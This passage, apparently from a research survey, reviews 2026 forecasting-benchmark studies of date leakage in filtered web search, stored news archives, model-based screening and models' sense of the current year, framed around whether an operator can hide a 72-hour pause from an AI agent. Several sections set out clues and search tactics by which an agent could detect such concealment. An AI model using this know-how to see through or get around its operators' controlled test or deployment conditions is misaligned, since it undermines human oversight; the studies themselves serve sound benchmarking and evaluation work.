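The simplest method is to use a search engine's own date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues audited this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. For each question, they set the cutoff to the day it opened, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches, and collected about 100 pages. They ran 393 questions through Google and got usable results for 389 of them from DuckDuckGo. A second model graded each page by how much it revealed about the answer.

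| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint of the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's grades matched people's grades on 76.1% of the 134 documents that both had graded, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

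Leaks also made the forecasts more accurate. The researchers gave a model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero. With leak-free pages the model scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With only the pages that contained major later information or the answer, it scored 0.108.

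An agent trying to work out the date can use any later event, not just one that answers a forecasting question. The share of all pages with later information is therefore the more relevant figure for a concealed pause. It was 33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which this information got past the filters:

- *Updated pages.* A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, so it passed a 2021 cutoff, but its editors had since added launches up to 2023.
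- *Related content.* A 2016 article about North Korea was itself free of later news, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- *Missing events.* A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.
- *Wrong dates.* A page marked as last updated in 2020 reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

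Because of the last problem, an operator cannot fix the filter just by checking the date printed on each page.

### From years to days

Leakage was lower for recent cutoffs. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. The researchers say this is because older pages have had longer to accumulate updates. If so, a three-day pause should leak less than a gap of several years.

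The audit does not show how much less. It reports results only by year, and every question had to be resolved before the researchers could use it. We also can't safely extend the trend down to three days, because leakage depends on what the agent searches for. Pages change at different rates, from football scores that update during a match to medieval history that may stay the same for a decade.

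Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested much shorter gaps. They took questions from two prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and chose ones due to close within 14 days. From 14 September 2026 they recorded what four commercial search services returned. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated two searches for each of 60 questions, using the services' date filters to exclude anything published after the last recording. The gap was less than three months, and yet the filtered results often gave the outcome away:

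| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 3% | 10% |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% |

The live results are not zero mainly because some outcomes were already apparent when the researchers recorded them and because the model that judged the results made mistakes. The fourth service, Parallel, had no suitable filter.

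Each filter failed differently. Exa removed every result it dated after the cutoff but let through the 61% it had not dated. Serper still returned results dated after the cutoff, which made up 12% of the total. Tavily attaches no dates, so nobody can check what its filter does.

These searches were about events during the gap, so the percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary browsing. They are a fair guide to what happens if an agent that has been stopped for three days asks about something due to happen in that time. An agent that suspects a pause could choose such questions deliberately.

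Tao and colleagues also found that search results change quickly. Two days after the first recording of a question, 71% of the web addresses were new. Part of this turnover occurred because a model planned new searches each time. Even so, if an operator shows an agent exactly the same results for several days, the agent is seeing something unusual.

However, a date in the future is a poor sign of a pause. Only 36.8% of the documents had a date, and 6.7% of those were dated after the researchers retrieved them, so about 2.5% of everything an honest search returned appeared to come from the future. Most of these were previews that carried the date of the coming event. An agent should look for an outcome that nobody could have known on 1 March, not just a page dated 3 March.

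### A world of stored articles

Operators can avoid these leaks by cutting the agent off from the live web. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays January to March 2026 to AI agents using an archive of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. The articles come from Common Crawl, which saves copies of web pages and records when it saved them, so later edits do not appear.

About 7.12 million articles were available when the simulation began on 24 December 2025. Each time the agent finished a day's work, it called a function that moved the simulation forward one day and added that day's articles. The archive grew by about 2,800 articles a day on average. An operator could deliver the same archive three days late, like the beacon outputs in "A live feed delivered with a constant delay", by holding back about 8,300 articles.

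The researchers took several precautions:

- Each agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and could connect to nothing outside it except the service that ran its language model.
- The sandbox contained only the folders of articles dated up to the simulated day, and the search tool refused later dates.
- The model that ranked search results had finished training in mid-2025, so it could not favour articles that later events had made important.

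They had first tried Brave, a search service with a date filter. An agent whose simulated date was 30 January 2026 searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a fan-written wiki page dated 9 January that listed the medallists from the 8 February race.

A stored archive is cheap compared with the agents that use it. FutureSim's search tool needs one high-end graphics processor, and one simulation with a metered model cost between $50 and $150. The main problem for an operator is that the archive covers only part of the web. FutureSim's agents could not open a company's website, a government database or a sports federation's results page. They had been told they had no web access, so this gave them no reason for suspicion. An agent that could browse freely until noon on 1 March would notice the loss of access.

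### Screening the live web

Several groups have tried to keep the breadth of the live web by checking each result before the agent sees it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the filter. They receive the question, the cutoff and the correct answer, and remove anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff. One model checks the short extracts in search results, and another checks any page the agent opens.

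Chai and colleagues ran five models on 61 past questions with and without the filter. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 without it and between 23 and 35 with it, and each model lost 25 to 37 points. Some of that loss may come from legitimate evidence that the filter removed by mistake, so the loss doesn't measure leakage alone.

The researchers checked the filter by labelling 150 search extracts and 150 pages by hand. It missed 2 of the 26 extracts and none of the 41 pages that it should have blocked. It also blocked 14 safe pages, about a quarter of all the pages it blocked. One was an article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the announcement. The researchers deliberately biased the filter toward blocking, because a missed leak can give the agent the answer, while a blocked article usually just means the agent has to search again.

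If an operator is concealing a pause, a missed leak may reveal the date to the agent, and heavy blocking is itself a clue. In one test, an agent looking for Apple's share price tried three websites and was told that access to two of them was restricted. An agent that repeatedly loses access to pages with current prices, but can still read old articles, might suspect that the date is being hidden from it.

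The filter would also need a different rule. Chai and colleagues could tell it which answer to hide, but an operator concealing a pause has to hide every later event, including ones the operator has never heard of. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, screened by date alone. Their system, FABench, asks 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, and its reviewing model sees neither the question nor the answer. The review works as follows:

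1. A search engine finds pages that it dates before the cutoff.
2. The system downloads each page as it is today. For Wikipedia, it uses the last version from before the cutoff instead.
3. The reviewer removes menus, advertisements and lists of recommended articles, which may contain newer headlines.
4. It judges whether people could have read the remaining text before the cutoff. If this is unclear, it can run two searches and read three other pages.
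5. The system withholds the whole page if it contains later information or if its timing remains unclear.

The agent never sees the search engine's own titles and extracts, because the engine produces them in the present. If the agent asks for a page that the system has withheld, it gets the same error message as for a broken link.

The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. To check its judgment, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of them. Fourteen pages, or 0.5%, had passed the first review but failed the second because they revealed later information. Because the same model did both reviews, the true number of misses could be higher.

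FABench combines the screened web with an archive of about 20.1 million news pages, and normally reserves half of each list of search results for each source. It does not replace pages that it withholds. In a sample of 700 forecasts, the system filled 91% of the places reserved for the archive but only 66% of those reserved for the web. Screening therefore reduces coverage of sources that the archive lacks, such as company and regulator websites. Screening for all the experiments cost about $1,200, or less than half a cent per page returned by a search.

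Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined four defences: a search engine's date filter, a language model that looks for leaks, limits on the dates data tools can return, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. An audit by a second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

Short gaps may be harder to screen in one respect. To hide a three-day pause, the reviewer has to tell a page written on 1 March from one written on 3 March, and many pages have no date. Chai and colleagues describe a question about the closing value of Japan's Nikkei share index on 23 January 2026, with a cutoff one day earlier. An undated social media post giving the index's value for another day got through the filter, and the agent answered with that number.

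### Recording searches while they are current

ForecastGym avoids screening for later information by saving the results of live searches and replaying them afterwards. Every two days, it sends each search service up to four planned searches about each question, and up to two more if the results leave gaps. The first release holds 131,000 results for 150 questions. Whatever a service returned was public by the day of the search, even if the page had the wrong date or its owner later rewrote it.

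Tao and colleagues write this condition as Eₜ ⊆ Wₜ, where Eₜ is the evidence recorded at time t and Wₜ is everything on the web by that time. This is the same relation as the one for public records in the containment argument. A saved set of search results is as convincing on 4 March as it was on 1 March.

The difficulty for an operator is that the agent chooses what to search for. ForecastGym's agents can only read saved results, and researchers who want different searches have to collect new data while other questions are still open. An operator who saved the results of a thousand likely searches at noon on 1 March would have nothing to return if the agent searched for anything else.

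An unexpected search is therefore a little like a challenge with a nonce, but much weaker, because an operator with a large enough archive can answer it from old pages. The search tests how much the operator saved. If the operator saved too little, the search may return no results, but an empty list also has many innocent explanations.

### Leaked answers and noticed pauses

All these benchmarks measure leaked answers, either by counting pages with later information or by comparing forecasting scores. None of them tests whether an agent notices that time has passed. FutureSim's instructions begin with the current simulated date. In FABench, the agent is told to forecast "as someone standing at" the cutoff, which makes clear that the date is part of the exercise.

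Information that improves an agent's forecast doesn't always reveal the date. A search engine may rank the eventual winner of an election first among the candidates because more people now look for her, which would help the agent predict the result without giving it any reason to doubt the date. A copyright notice for the following year could reveal the date but would not help with the forecast.

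An agent may also see decisive evidence of the date without using it. FABench ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI, a program for running coding agents. Codex CLI adds the date of the run before the researchers' instructions, so both models were told the real date while they searched an archive that ended on 1 July. Knowing the date did not spoil the benchmark, because the date alone does not reveal any outcome, but it would have exposed a concealed pause immediately.

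The same problem can arise without web access. Coding agents constantly see file timestamps, the dates in a project's history and the logs of programs they have run. An operator has to adjust the computer's clock and all of these records so that they agree.

### A model's built-in idea of the year

A language model also has some idea of the date from its training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by asking models directly what year it was and by giving them phrases such as "In 1960 there" to complete. A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while one that continues with "will" treats it as future. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones.

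For 13 models with only their initial training, the implied year was on average about 10 months from the end of their training data. The year a model gives when asked directly depends mostly on its later training on following instructions.

The researchers then tried to change the model's year by stating a new one in its instructions. They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a small model that they had trained with instructions of this kind. When asked the year, the model gave the new one 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched the new year only 1.7% of the time, and the year its grammar implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the new year when asked, and its grammar matched 53.3% of the time.

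An operator can therefore usually make a model state a false date by telling it one. The model's grammar may still reflect another year, but this does not help it to detect a pause of days, because an average error of 10 months is about a hundred times as long as 72 hours. The built-in year also comes from training, so it does not advance during a pause from 1 March to 4 March.

Training limits how old the false world can be. An operator cannot convincingly present March as the current date to a model trained on events from June. Forecasting researchers therefore use questions from after a model's training data ends. Among the FABench models whose developers state when their training data ends, Claude Opus 5.5 has the latest date, June 2026, so a cutoff of 1 July was only just late enough. An operator who replaced an agent's model with a newer one during a pause could reveal the pause.

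### Judging how long something took

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, studied whether language models can judge elapsed time. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the researchers proposed that a model could estimate time from the amount of text:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

Researchers showed models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to write. With no other information, six models were right between 67% and 92% of the time, so most associated longer text with longer writing time to some extent. When they added timestamps that gave the longer response the shorter writing time, the two models trained for extended reasoning followed the timestamps in at least 98% of cases. One small model did so in only 27%.

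This method cannot detect a concealed pause. A stopped model produces no tokens, so the formula gives zero for a pause of 72 hours or a year. The researchers describe a waiting model as "in temporal isolation" and able to learn about the wait only from the next input, which the operator controls. Timestamps do not help either if the operator writes them, and the models that reasoned best relied on timestamps most.

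### How the cost grows with access

If a fraction q of the pages that reach an agent contain later information, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of n pages contains some is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of pages that leak | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, with a date filter alone | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5%, as in Murphy's audit | 14% | 78% | Almost 100% |
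| 0.5%, as in FABench's second review | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Real leaks tend to cluster on certain topics, and these rates come from gaps longer than three days. The table also doesn't measure whether the agent would notice a leak. But it shows why even a very good filter may eventually fail. In FABench's web-only test, searches by the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned about 250 pages per question, including repeats. At the second review's rate, about one of those 250 pages would have contained later information that the reviewer missed.

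The operator's work therefore depends mainly on what the agent can reach:

| What the agent can reach | What the operator has to do for a 72-hour pause | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed feed of public records | Save the records and deliver them late | Nothing in the records themselves |
| A closed archive | Store dated articles and block the network | Dates in the surrounding software |
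| Open web search | Screen every result, or answer from a very large archive | One missed page, or too many missing ones |
| Live conversation | Control what each side tells the other | One remark about the date or the news |

An operator can more easily keep an agent in an old world by limiting its access to information. This works best if the agent has never had broader access. If it could search freely before the pause but has only stored articles afterwards, the change is evidence of concealment. The same is true if an operator who has always forwarded challenges suddenly stops.

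Live conversation is the hardest to control because the other person reacts to what the agent writes. The operator can save a person's old messages, but not replies to questions the agent has yet to ask. A language model could check new messages for later news as easily as it checks web pages, but removing part of a message may leave a reply that makes no sense. The operator also has to check what the agent sends. If the agent mentions that today is 1 March, the other person will probably correct it, unless that person is helping the operator.
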